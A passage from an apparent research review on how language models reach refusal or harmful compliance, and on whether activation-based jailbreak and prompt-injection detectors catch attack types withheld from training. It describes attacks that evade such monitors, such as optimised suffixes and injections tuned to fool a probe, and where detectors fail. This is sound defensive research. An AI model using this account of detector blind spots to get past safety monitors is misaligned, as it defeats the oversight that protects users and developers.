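A single direction still controlled refusal in 94% of cases when the model could rewrite its reasoning, so these results don't rule out a single control. They show that part of the direction's effect passes through the reasoning the model writes. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and did not check which statements in the reasoning made the difference.

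### Routes to refusal and routes to compliance

A model's reasons for refusing are different from the ways an attacker can get past refusal, such as hiding the harm or stopping the harm signal from causing refusal. Finding 11 refusal directions therefore doesn't mean there are 11 routes to harmful compliance.

Joad and colleagues study routes to refusal, as do Khindkar and Povarova. Joad and colleagues excluded harmful prompts that the model had answered when they selected their refusal latents, so their shared core describes refusals, not successful attacks. Wang and colleagues measure which interventions turn refusal on or off. Yang and colleagues measure compliance, but they caused it by steering or by replacing the reasoning, not with a jailbreak.

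Wollschläger and colleagues also mainly study interventions, but they tested whether a prompt could use one of their independent directions. They trained gibberish suffixes to suppress that direction, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. It is therefore possible for a prompt to produce compliance through this direction, but the test doesn't show that ordinary attacks work this way.

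An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), did examine routes to compliance under ordinary attacks. For each type of jailbreak, it averaged the change in activations that the jailbreak caused at the end of the request. These "jailbreak vectors" mostly had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Subtracting a vector built from one type also blocked other types. Across four models, at most 14% of previously successful attacks still worked on average, whichever vector was subtracted.

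Ball and colleagues suggested that different jailbreaks may share an internal mechanism, but the individual changes in activations also clustered clearly by type of attack. Both findings make sense if the attacks change different things early on but all depend on the same later decision. The transfer between attacks is therefore good evidence of shared control, but weak evidence that the attacks take the same route. Some of the effect was also disruption, since random vectors of the same length stopped 29% to 43% of the attacks.

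## Does a detector trained on known routes catch an unknown one?

A detector trained on known routes often misses an unknown one. Subtracting a vector built from one type of jailbreak can block other types, but a detector trained on some attacks may do no better than chance on the rest. In a few tests detectors have transferred almost perfectly, though the attacks in those tests had a lot in common. The main studies withhold named attacks, datasets or applications from training, rather than routes defined by internal states. When a detector fails such a test, the cause could be a new route, a badly placed threshold or a quirk of the data.

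### Leave-one-route-out validation

The most direct test of a detector on unknown routes has five steps:

1. Group the examples by route.
2. Withhold every example of one route.
3. Train the detector on the other routes, and use only those to choose its layer, settings and threshold.
4. Test it on the withheld route, together with harmless examples that it has not seen.
5. Put the route back, withhold the next one, and repeat until each has had its turn.

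Each round is called a fold. The result for route r is

score(r) = M(f₋ᵣ, Dᵣ),

where f₋ᵣ is the detector trained without route r, Dᵣ is the test data for that route, and M is a measure such as the share of attacks caught. If the detector catches 96%, 94%, 90% and 20% of attacks on four routes, the mean is 75%. That could pass for a mediocre detector, but an attacker who finds the fourth route will get past it four times out of five. The worst fold therefore belongs beside the mean.

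Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Tuning the threshold on the withheld route uses information that nobody would have when deploying the detector against an unknown route. The same harmful request can also appear under several attacks, so a careful tester keeps all versions of it on one side of the split.

A random split tests the detector on new examples of routes it was trained on, not on an unknown route. With 1,000 examples from each of four routes, a random 80/20 split puts about 800 from every route in the training data.

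Withholding a named attack comes closer to testing an unknown route, but attack names don't match routes exactly. If two role-play attacks share a route and only one is withheld, the detector still trains on that route, which makes the test too easy. Withholding a dataset has the same problem, and it can also make the test too hard, because datasets differ in topic, length, formatting and labelling. A true leave-one-route-out test needs groups based on internal states, and researchers first have to find those groups without labels, which the next section covers.

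### Withholding an attack

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested detectors called probes on attack methods left out of training. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Another model graded whether each attempt succeeded. The probes predicted success from activations at the last token of the prompt, on data balanced so that guessing would be right half the time.

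When the training data included every type of attack, probes that averaged activations over all layers were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, withheld each in turn from training, and tested the probes on it. Mean accuracy was typically under 70%, accuracy often fell below chance, and only a few probes exceeded 80%. Nonlinear probes didn't solve the problem.

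The exception was a Mistral model that, according to Kirch and colleagues, had no safety fine-tuning. All types of probe did consistently better on withheld attacks in this model. Perhaps a model with little safety training has fewer mechanisms for an attack to get around, and so fewer routes. But the typical attack also succeeded 26% of the time in this model, compared with 2% to 10% in the others, so the probes had more successes to learn from. With only one such model, we can't separate the two explanations.

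Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. That fits the evidence for several routes, but a probe could also do well on familiar attacks by recognising the method and learning how often it works. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best method succeeded 40% of the time and the median method 4%, so knowing the method helps predict whether an attack will succeed. A probe can't learn the success rate of a method withheld from training, so its accuracy on that method could drop even if every attack took the same route.

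Some folds were also small. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, no attack succeeded more than 14% of the time, or about 42 times in 300. A balanced test of one attack would have at most 84 examples and a typical error of about 5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 46% would not show that a probe was worse than guessing. But the requests used in a withheld attack could also appear in training under other attacks, which should have made the test easier.

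### Withholding a dataset

Later work used more data, but mostly to detect whether a prompt is malicious rather than whether it will succeed. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) introduced leave-one-dataset-out testing to this field, adapting an established method that withholds one domain at a time. Its benchmark combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in text the model will process, such as an email or a web page. Fomin merged two of the datasets, leaving 17 folds.

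For a linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with withheld datasets. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the drop was 0.08 to 0.165. Six datasets came with their own test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy when the probe had and had not seen the source:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset withheld |
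|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little.

One suspect is a dataset shortcut. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognises the dataset gets the label for free. Recognising it is easy: a classifier identified the source from sparse-autoencoder features with 96.6% accuracy. To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin computed

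retention = min over datasets i of (weight without dataset i / weight with all datasets).

If a feature's weight drops from 2 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.1. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama model, 14 had a retention of 0.5 or less.

But removing those 14 features changed AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on withheld datasets by an average of 1.75 points. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on another. Information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about its harmfulness, so it's hard to remove one without the other. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap.

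Another weakness of the 0.912 figure is that it pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, and many of the datasets have only one label. A malicious prompt scored by one probe is therefore often compared with a harmless prompt scored by another, and a difference in scale between the probes looks like a ranking error.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, also calculated AUROC within each fold, in a larger test with 29 datasets and the same Llama model. They could do this for only seven folds, because the other 22 datasets had a single label. The best probe, which used every token of the user's message, averaged 0.918. A linear probe that read one token scored 0.998 on familiar data but averaged only 0.814 on withheld datasets. The 0.918 is usually compared with the 0.998, although the two figures come from different probes.

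At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 97.4% of attacks from familiar datasets and 38.9% from withheld ones. David and colleagues reset the threshold for each withheld dataset, so a shifted threshold can't explain the drop. The 38.9% is an average, and rates for individual withheld datasets ranged from 0.5% to 93.5%.

With a fixed threshold, the probes' accuracy ranged from almost 0 to 100% across the 29 datasets. Every probe flagged at least 97% of one set of harmless conversations in which a model used tools. On another set of harmless tool requests, the linear probe was right 7.3% of the time and the best probe by AUROC 99.5%. But on one set of injections, the linear probe caught every attack, while the probe with the highest overall accuracy caught 6.6%. A harmless conversation isn't a route to harmful compliance, so at least the false alarms must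 have a cause other than an unknown route.

### Matched negatives

Testing a detector on a withheld group doesn't expose a shortcut that exists in every group. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found such a shortcut in the usual test for injection probes. They ran six open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, as tool-using agents in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications, and collected about 23,000 runs per model.

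The usual test compares moments just after the agent has read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given seven numbers about position and length, and no data from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. A probe that relied on position and length would therefore also seem to generalise well.

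Kale and Vishwanath removed these clues with matched negatives, harmless examples that match the attacks in everything except the property of interest. For each injection, they took a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injected text. They also made a look-alike by putting a harmless notice in the formatted block that had held the attacker's request. In familiar applications, the probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 in the usual test to 0.87 against clean twins.

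At the default threshold the probes flagged most of the harmless examples. Adding clean twins, look-alikes and other clean conversations to the training data, along with attacks in plain text, greatly reduced these false alarms:

| Share flagged (median of six models) | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
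|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Part of the improvement comes from a different way of fitting the probe, which alone reduced the share of clean twins flagged in familiar applications from 80% to 59%. The rest comes from the data. Clean twins mainly removed the position shortcut, and look-alikes removed the formatting shortcut.

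In unfamiliar applications, the new probe misses many more plain-text attacks than the standard probe (last row) because its scores are lower there, so fewer attacks cross the old threshold. It still generalises, since it separates those attacks from their clean twins better than the standard probe does, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78.

### High AUROC, missed attacks

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and twelve families of jailbreak. All twelve families were held out at once rather than in rotation. The linear probe, for example, was trained on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts that included none of them.

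The linear probe's AUROC, averaged over the families, ranged from 0.88 to 0.95 across models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts, the probe caught an average of 40% to 71% of attacks. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 19% to 42%.

The clearest mismatch between AUROC and the share of attacks caught involved MTK, a detector that compares a prompt with stored harmful and harmless examples at each layer, and SAA, an attack that adds a suffix to the request. In Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on SAA but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a lower threshold that flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, MTK caught all the attacks.

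A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks if their scores are bunched just below the threshold. If every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%, AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks, and one that flags the top 7% catches them all.

Other failures were not caused by the threshold. On the same attack in Llama 3, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.586, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.090, which means it usually scored attacks lower than harmless prompts.

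Thresholds can also flag too many harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues chose thresholds on a tidy set of written instructions, aiming to flag 5%, but MTK flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from one collection of real conversations. Shire and Kim found a similar failure after model updates, though here the users changed rather than the model.

### When transfer is almost perfect

Two studies report that detectors work almost as well on unfamiliar attacks as on familiar ones. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on one of six types of prompt injection and tested it on all six. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, AUROC was 1.000 for every pairing of training type and test type, in each of four combinations of task and instructions.

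The probe doesn't read activations directly. For each attention head, it uses

ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data).

If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the developer's instructions and 0.1 to the document being processed, ρ is 0.75. Injected commands tend to draw attention towards the document, whether they pretend to come from an administrator or tell the model to ignore its instructions. The six types might therefore share an early step, which would explain the perfect transfer.

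The probe could also be relying on a shortcut in the data. Nearly all the attack templates demand that the model's whole response be exactly a given string, and every one ends with the same sentence forbidding punctuation, explanation and preamble. A probe that recognised this ending would also score 1.000 on every pair. Qin and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They used two automated methods to create injections without the fixed templates and optimised them to evade this probe. Their full system still blocked all 99 that would have succeeded, though they tested only one task. Adding the closing sentence to harmless documents, or removing it from the attacks, would test for the shortcut more directly.

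The test across the six types used the presence probe, which detects whether an injection is present, so even if the transfer is real, it doesn't show that a probe can predict whether the model will obey. On one task with the strictest instructions, an ideal injection detector would have flagged all 500 injections, though none switched the model's behaviour. Across models and tasks, the presence probe's score predicted which injections would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for a separate probe trained to predict success.

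The other near-perfect result concerns attacks that try to make a model reveal its system prompt. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) withheld each of four attack families in turn. Their detector, AdvGuard, caught an average of 99.98% of the withheld attacks with no false alarms.

AdvGuard reads only the user's queries, not the model's internal state. It links similar queries from the same session into a graph, then classifies the graph's shape. Attackers who repeatedly reword a question leave a growing cluster of related queries, whichever tool they use to reword it. This shared pattern could come from how these attacks work rather than from an accident of the data, but it doesn't show whether the attacks share a route inside the model.

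The result may also overstate how well AdvGuard catches unfamiliar attacks. In the main test, which mixed attacks with ordinary traffic, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attacks. A detector has no obvious reason to do better on attack families it has never seen, so the two tests probably differ in difficulty.

### Telling a new route from other causes

When a detector fails on a withheld group, the easiest check is to compare its AUROC within that group with the share of attacks it catches at the original threshold. If AUROC is high but the detector catches few attacks, researchers can reset the threshold using harmless examples from the same source. If detection then recovers, as it might for the plain-text injections in new applications, the scores had shifted and researchers don't need to assume a new route. If it doesn't recover, the attacks' scores overlap with those of the highest-scoring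 harmless prompts, and this detector can catch them only by raising more false alarms.

An AUROC near 0.5 or below is more consistent with a new route, but an artefact could also produce it. Matched examples help identify which part of a prompt is responsible. Tehabsim and colleagues combined 850 different harmful requests with SAA's template and suffixes. In Llama 3, MTK detected 0.7% of these prompts, but 96.9% after they removed only the suffix, so the suffix was preventing detection.

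That still doesn't show that the suffix sends the model down a different route, since it might only disturb the activations that the detector reads. Ordinary typing errors can do this. When David and colleagues added about three small errors to each message, their linear probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false positive rate. But when they compared models' replies to clean and mistyped prompts, including some with far heavier errors, a judge model found that the models had understood the same request in 94.6% of cases.

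A typo sharply changes the activation at the mistyped token, but most of the effect fades within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and trained the probe to read at the end of that text. Typing errors then reduced detection by only 0.6 points. Moving the probe also raised detection on withheld datasets from 38.9% to 47.2%, so part of the loss on those datasets came from where the probe was reading.

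Retraining with some examples from the withheld group tests whether the detector merely lacked the right data. The examples used for retraining must be separate from those used for testing. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 stored prompts with prompts written in the form of SAA, then reset the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts:

| Model | SAA caught, before → after | Other eleven families caught, before → after |
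|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |

Replacing the same number of training examples with ordinary harmful prompts did not help, so the form of the examples mattered. In Llama 3 and Vicuna, the internal signals clearly contained enough information to catch SAA, but the detector had lacked suitable examples. Training it to catch SAA made it somewhat worse at catching other attacks, and in Mistral the change made everything worse.

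If the detector succeeds after retraining, it may have learned something about how the attack works, or it may have learned to recognise SAA's formatting. Testing it on harmless requests in the same format would show which, just as look-alikes did for injections. As with the truth probes in an earlier section, retraining also helps to show whether a direction failed because it was learned from too few routes or because no direction can work at that layer.

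None of these checks is enough by itself to establish a new route, because a route is defined by the model's internal states, not by a detector's mistakes. If a failure remains after all of them, the next step is to compare the model's activations on the missed attacks with those on the caught ones. Interventions could then show whether the differences affect compliance.

### What a few folds can show

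One genuine failure is enough to show that a detector doesn't catch every route, but a detector that passes every fold may still miss others. If the tested routes are a random, independent sample of all routes, a detector that passes four out of four folds could still miss up to 53% of the remaining routes, at the 95% confidence level. The limit is 26% with ten folds and 10% with 29. The formula for K folds is 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

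Even these limits are optimistic, because attackers don't choose routes at random but keep trying until something works. The folds are also rarely independent. The twelve families of Tehabsim and colleagues include three versions of one persuasion attack, which differ in the model that wrote the text. Passing all three would be closer to one independent success than to three.

The worst fold is informative but noisy. If a detector truly caught 80% of attacks on each of ten routes, and each fold had 20 examples, the worst fold would typically score about 65% by chance. One of the persuasion families has 19 prompts, so a single prompt moves its result by 5 points. Larger folds don't always help as much as their size suggests. For example, the 500 original SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request with different suffixes.

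Results can also vary with how the detector is trained. Across 50 random draws that changed MTK's stored prompts, the test sample and other random parts of the detector, MTK caught between 0 and 100% of SAA attacks in Mistral, with a median of 30%. The published settings happened to give 100%. Repeating each fold with different training samples would reveal such instability, but adding prompts from the same attacks would not increase the number of routes tested.

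## How can routes be discovered without labels?

Researchers can look for routes without labels by recording many trajectories that reach the same outcome and clustering similar ones. Each cluster is only a candidate route, because many clustering methods divide the data even when no separate groups exist. Chemical physicists have found routes between molecular states this way. Researchers have used similar methods to group language models' maths solutions and phases of their reasoning, but no study covered here has discovered and confirmed routes to harmful compliance.

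### Two paths across a surface

Pigeon, Stoltz and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Surface Reaction Rates by Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, simulated a water molecule attached to alumina, a material used in catalysts. The molecule can rotate from one stable position to another. They collected many successful rotations using a type of rare-event method covered in the next section, then tried to work out whether they all followed the same path.

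Because the trajectories had different lengths, the researchers compared them at five evenly spaced values of a coordinate that tracked progress, using the first structure in each trajectory to reach each value. They described the atoms around the water's oxygen in each structure with a list of 2,100 numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduced each list to four numbers that kept at least 90% of the variation. With four numbers for each of its five structures, each trajectory became a list of 20 numbers.

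They grouped these lists with K-means, which places a chosen number of cluster centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. They found two paths. On the more common "side" path, the molecule passed close to a third stable position without settling there. The rarer "top" path resembled the one previously found by a standard calculation of a single low-energy path.

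K-means needed three clusters to find these two paths, because it tends to split a large group before it isolates a small one. Suppose 900 trajectories from one route are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and 20 from another route sit at 5. With two clusters, separating the routes correctly gives a total squared distance of 1,200. Cutting the large group in half and adding the 20 to the nearer half gives about 606. K-means minimises this total, so it returns the wrong division. With three clusters, the rare route gets its own cluster.

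Pigeon and colleagues recognised the two paths by looking at the trajectory closest to each cluster's centre, but some trajectories were still in the wrong cluster.

### Routes that differ only in order

Some routes pass through the same states in different orders. If one route visits region P and then Q, and another visits Q and then P, their averages over time can be identical. A snapshot taken in P doesn't show which route the process is on.

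*Augmented Transition Path Theory for Sequences of Events* (Lorpaiboon, Weare and Dinner, 2022) deals with this by adding a label to the state. In its first example, a process goes from A to B, and only the trajectories through an intermediate region C are of interest. The label is 0 until the process leaves A, 1 until it first enters C, 2 until it leaves C for the last time, 3 until it reaches B, and 4 afterwards. Two moments with the same measurements but different labels count as different states, each with its own committor. Researchers can then apply transition path theory to the labelled states and calculate how much of the successful flow follows a given sequence of events.

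The label can depend on the future. A process that has just left C has label 3 if it goes straight on to B, but label 2 if it will enter C again first. The theory therefore uses the probability of each label, and it requires the labelled process to have the Markov property. With this approach, researchers can estimate the flow from many short pieces of trajectory, even if none of them runs all the way from A to B.

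This method separates routes that clustering might merge, but someone has to specify the events first. In a language model, the text includes everything that came before, so the full state includes the order of events. Researchers lose that order when they reduce a trajectory to an average or a few measurements. They could restore it by adding a label for, say, whether the harm signal rose before or after the model began to comply.

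### Choosing what to compare

The procedure used for the water molecule also applies to language models, with activations in place of atoms. Each step involves a choice that can create a false route or merge two real ones.

The first step is to choose which layers and tokens to read. In the *HARC* results, persona and rewriting attacks looked different at the end of the prompt but alike during the reply, so clustering only the reply could merge them. Reading single tokens can instead split one route into several, because a difference in the latest words may be enough to change the activations. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) therefore reads the last layer only at the end of each sentence. It found that changes between sentences were much larger than changes between tokens, which mainly reflected syntax.

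The next step is to align the trajectories. The simplest way is to match them by time, comparing the 50th token of one reply with the 50th of another, or halfway points with halfway points. But replies that follow the same route at different speeds can then look as if they took different routes. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They repeatedly cut off its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing 32% of the way through the shortest quarter of reasoning texts, but 60% of the way through the longest quarter. Comparing all the texts at 45% would mix many settled decisions with unsettled ones, and the two groups could look like two routes.

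Dynamic time warping removes differences in speed. It matches the points of two sequences in order, allowing one point to match several, and chooses the matching with the smallest total distance. The sequences (0, 0, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 4, 4) are 8 apart when compared position by position, but 0 apart after warping, because every 0 can match a 0 and every 4 a 4. But timing can also distinguish routes. In the hint experiment described earlier, the model settled on its answer much sooner with a hint than without one, and warping could hide that difference.

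The third option is to align replies by their progress towards the outcome, as with the water molecule. For a language model, researchers could compare replies at the points where the committor first reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. Estimating the committor takes many samples, and if a single token moves it from 10% to 90%, all three points fall on the same activation. A coordinate that is easier to compute, such as a probe's score, may not change at all on one of the routes.

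### Distances and dimensions

The distance measure determines which differences count. Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector, so it merges routes that differ only in the strength of a signal. Straight-line distance includes length, but ordinary variation across thousands of dimensions can hide a difference between routes, as it can with distance from the centre, described earlier.

Researchers usually reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. PCA keeps the directions of greatest variation, which may reflect topic or language instead of route. If half the prompts are about chemistry and half about fraud, the main direction could separate the topics and produce two false routes. PCA could also discard the directions that distinguish the real routes. Carson and Reisizadeh kept 40 dimensions, which held about half of the variation, while Okcu and colleagues kept 100, which held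 78%.

The description of the molecule gave mirror-image arrangements of atoms the same numbers. Otherwise, one path and its mirror image could have formed two clusters. The same request in English and French is not guaranteed to produce the same activations.

### How many clusters?

Researchers often choose the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which compares two distances for each point. If a is the point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the score is

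s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A point with a = 2 and b = 4 scores 0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1, and the average over all points measures how well separated the clusters are.

In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose how to split hard logic problems into easier ones, then tested whether its explanations fell into distinct strategies. They clustered 2,000 reasoning traces with K-means, trying three to ten clusters, and found no clear separation. The best average silhouette score was only 0.088, with ten clusters, and they note that well-separated clusters typically score above 0.5. The weak clusters reflected vocabulary, such as "clause frequency" or "setting true".

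But this study clustered weighted counts of words and word pairs, not activations, and a typical trace had only one to three sentences. The result shows that these explanations don't divide neatly by wording, but the model could still have several internal routes.

A high silhouette score can mislead too. If points are spread evenly along a line and K-means cuts the line in half, the average score is about 0.63, even though no gap separates the halves. The score is also undefined for a single cluster, so choosing the number of clusters with the highest score always gives at least two, even when there is only one group.

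HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering method, groups points in crowded regions and labels the rest as noise. When Okcu and colleagues applied it to activations averaged over sentences, it labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise. Most of the sentences may lie on a continuum, or the data may be too sparse in so many dimensions for HDBSCAN to detect real groups. They used K-means with 12 clusters instead, partly because it assigns every sentence to a cluster. The 12 clusters are a reasonable summary of the data, but they are not evidence for 12 natural kinds of sentence.

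### Maths solutions grouped by approach

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whole solutions. Eight open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each solved 3,800 problems from five collections. The researchers ran every finished solution through the model again and recorded each component's average activation size and an estimate of its importance. They reduced these measurements to 20 dimensions and clustered them separately for each model and collection, using silhouette scores to choose the number of clusters, from 5 to 12. The 40 analyses produced 225 clusters in total.

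These measurements leave out some differences between routes. Averaging over the whole solution removes the order of the steps. Recording only the size of the activations also removes their direction, so moving 4 units left looks the same as moving 4 units right.

Goudarzi and colleagues tested their clusters in three ways. They first compared each clustering with 200 random divisions into groups of the same sizes, and the real clusters had a higher silhouette score every time. This is weak evidence, because K-means forms compact groups and would easily score higher than random divisions even on evenly spread points. The silhouette scores were only 0.123 to 0.323. In one collection of competition problems, all eight models had five clusters, the smallest number allowed, so fewer might have fitted better.

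In the second test, two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, judged whether the five solutions closest to each cluster's centre followed the same specific approach. A cluster passed if at least four of them did. The judges passed 82% and 77% of the clusters, compared with 6% and 11% of sets drawn at random from other clusters. One cluster contained problems from geometry, algebra, number theory and precalculus, all solved by writing equations and eliminating variables.

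So solutions with similar internal measurements tend to use similar methods. But the test doesn't show gaps between the clusters, since any five neighbouring solutions in a continuous cloud might also be alike. Comparing against five neighbours of a randomly chosen solution would be stricter.

The third test used 50 problems. Some prompts asked for different methods, while others changed only the wording. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of the reworded prompts stayed in the same cluster as the original, but in Mistral-7B only 48% did. When the prompts asked for different methods, the solutions fell into at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model.

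Those two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because a problem counts as shifted if any one of its solutions lands in a different cluster. In the smallest Qwen model, 28% of reworded prompts changed cluster. If three prompts for the same problem each had that chance independently, up to 63% of problems would count as shifted because of wording alone. The observed figure was 64%. In Ministral-8B, the same calculation gives at most 45%, but the observed figure was 94%. The evidence that clusters follow the method is therefore strong for some models and weak for others. None of the three tests controls for solution length, which could also change with the method.

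When the researchers clustered the words of the same solutions, 82% of the clusters consisted mostly of one mathematical topic, compared with 37% of the clusters built from internal measurements. This supports the main claim because it shows that the internal clusters don't just copy the vocabulary. Text and activations can therefore group differently, so the negative result on text from Erata and colleagues is weak evidence about activations.

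### Phases within a trajectory

Clusters of single tokens or sentences are phases that a trajectory passes through, not routes. The order in which a trajectory visits these phases could help to identify its route.

Okcu and colleagues found that some of their 12 sentence clusters were more common around decisions. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model's preferred move became final, compared with 5.9% of sentences at matched positions in the same reasoning texts. Matching positions matters because some kinds of sentence naturally come later in a text. Four clusters were more common when the preferred move changed, whether from good to bad or from bad to good, so they seem to reflect changes of decision in general rather than mistakes.

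The meaning of the clusters is less clear. They agreed only weakly with separate labels for what each sentence was doing, such as reading the grid or solving the problem, scoring 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Raw activations can also jump between clusters from one token to the next. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, tried to learn a more stable description. They trained one network, f, to compress the middle-layer activations up to the current token into 128 numbers, and another, T, to predict the next 128 from the current ones. Training reduces the difference

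|T(f(xₜ)) − f̄(xₜ₊₁)|,

where xₜ is the sequence of activations up to token t, and f̄ is a slowly updated copy of f.

They applied this to GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to maths problems, sorted the compressed states into 64 clusters and merged these into 12 groups. The group stayed the same over stretches of text and changed at sensible points, such as when the model stopped manipulating an equation and began testing values. Clustering raw activations, PCA features or sparse autoencoder features in the same way produced groups that switched often and mostly followed individual words.

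Some of this stability comes from the training, which rewards states that are easy to predict from the previous state. But the method does more than smooth the data. In a test on a small model, using text that moved from a football match to a rainstorm to a library, the learned states changed sharply at both boundaries. An average over the last four tokens was smooth but blurred them.

The clusters also have some influence on the model's behaviour. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one by one. Steering it towards a cluster associated with recalling formulas made it use n(n + 1)/2 instead. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 61, it used the formula regardless of steering, so steering could only select a method that was already plausible for that prompt. Steering towards another cluster, associated with resolving ambiguity, produced the expected behaviour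 on 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 when steering with sparse autoencoder features.

Researchers could look for routes by comparing the order in which whole solutions pass through these groups. They could also treat entry into a group as an event in Lorpaiboon and colleagues' theory.

### When does a cluster count as a route?

A real route should reappear in new data. Researchers can cluster two random halves of their trajectories separately, use each result to classify the same new trajectories, and measure how well the two classifications agree. Pigeon and colleagues ran K-means from 20 random starting points, which guards against a poor starting point but not an unusual sample. Stable clusters also aren't enough to show that routes are distinct, because points spread evenly along a line would split at about the same place every time despite having no separate groups.

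The cluster should also remain when the wording is controlled. One way to check this is to reword the prompts, as Goudarzi and colleagues did. Another is to sample many replies to a single jailbreak prompt and cluster those that comply. Differences between the clusters then cannot come from the prompt's wording, although they can still come from the wording of the replies. This method finds only routes that separate during the reply, because the activation at the end of the prompt is the same in every sample.

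Finally, the clusters should respond differently to the same intervention. Researchers could check this with the crossover experiment suggested earlier, adding the harmfulness direction to clusters of harmful replies instead of to named attacks. The steering results of Ustaomeroglu and Qu show that pushing a model towards a cluster can change its behaviour, but not that two groups of trajectories react differently to the same push. Okcu and colleagues also edited activations, but did not use their clusters to choose the edits. Steering towards a chosen move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction.

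Researchers have done very little to discover routes to harmful compliance without labels. Ball and colleagues found that activation changes cluster by type of jailbreak, and *HARC* found different patterns for different attacks, but both studies started from named attacks whose wording differs. Pan and colleagues showed that removing one direction affected refusal of one attack family and not others. This is the right kind of intervention, but they studied refusal rather than harmful compliance and knew the attack families in advance.

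Ustaomeroglu and Qu studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's mistaken view, which is closer to harmful behaviour. States learned without labels predicted sycophancy better than chance, but adding labels during training improved the predictions. A clustering that describes a model's reasoning well may therefore miss the distinction that matters for safety. If clusters of harmful replies passed all three tests, researchers could withhold those clusters, instead of named attacks, when testing detectors.

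## How can sampling find routes that nobody has seen?

Sampling can find unseen routes by making a rare outcome common enough to study, then correcting for the distortion this causes. Physicists have long done this with molecules, and in 2026 several groups adapted these methods to language models. The main weakness is that many samplers keep returning to the first route they find, and no sampler's results can show that every route has been found.

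### The cost of waiting

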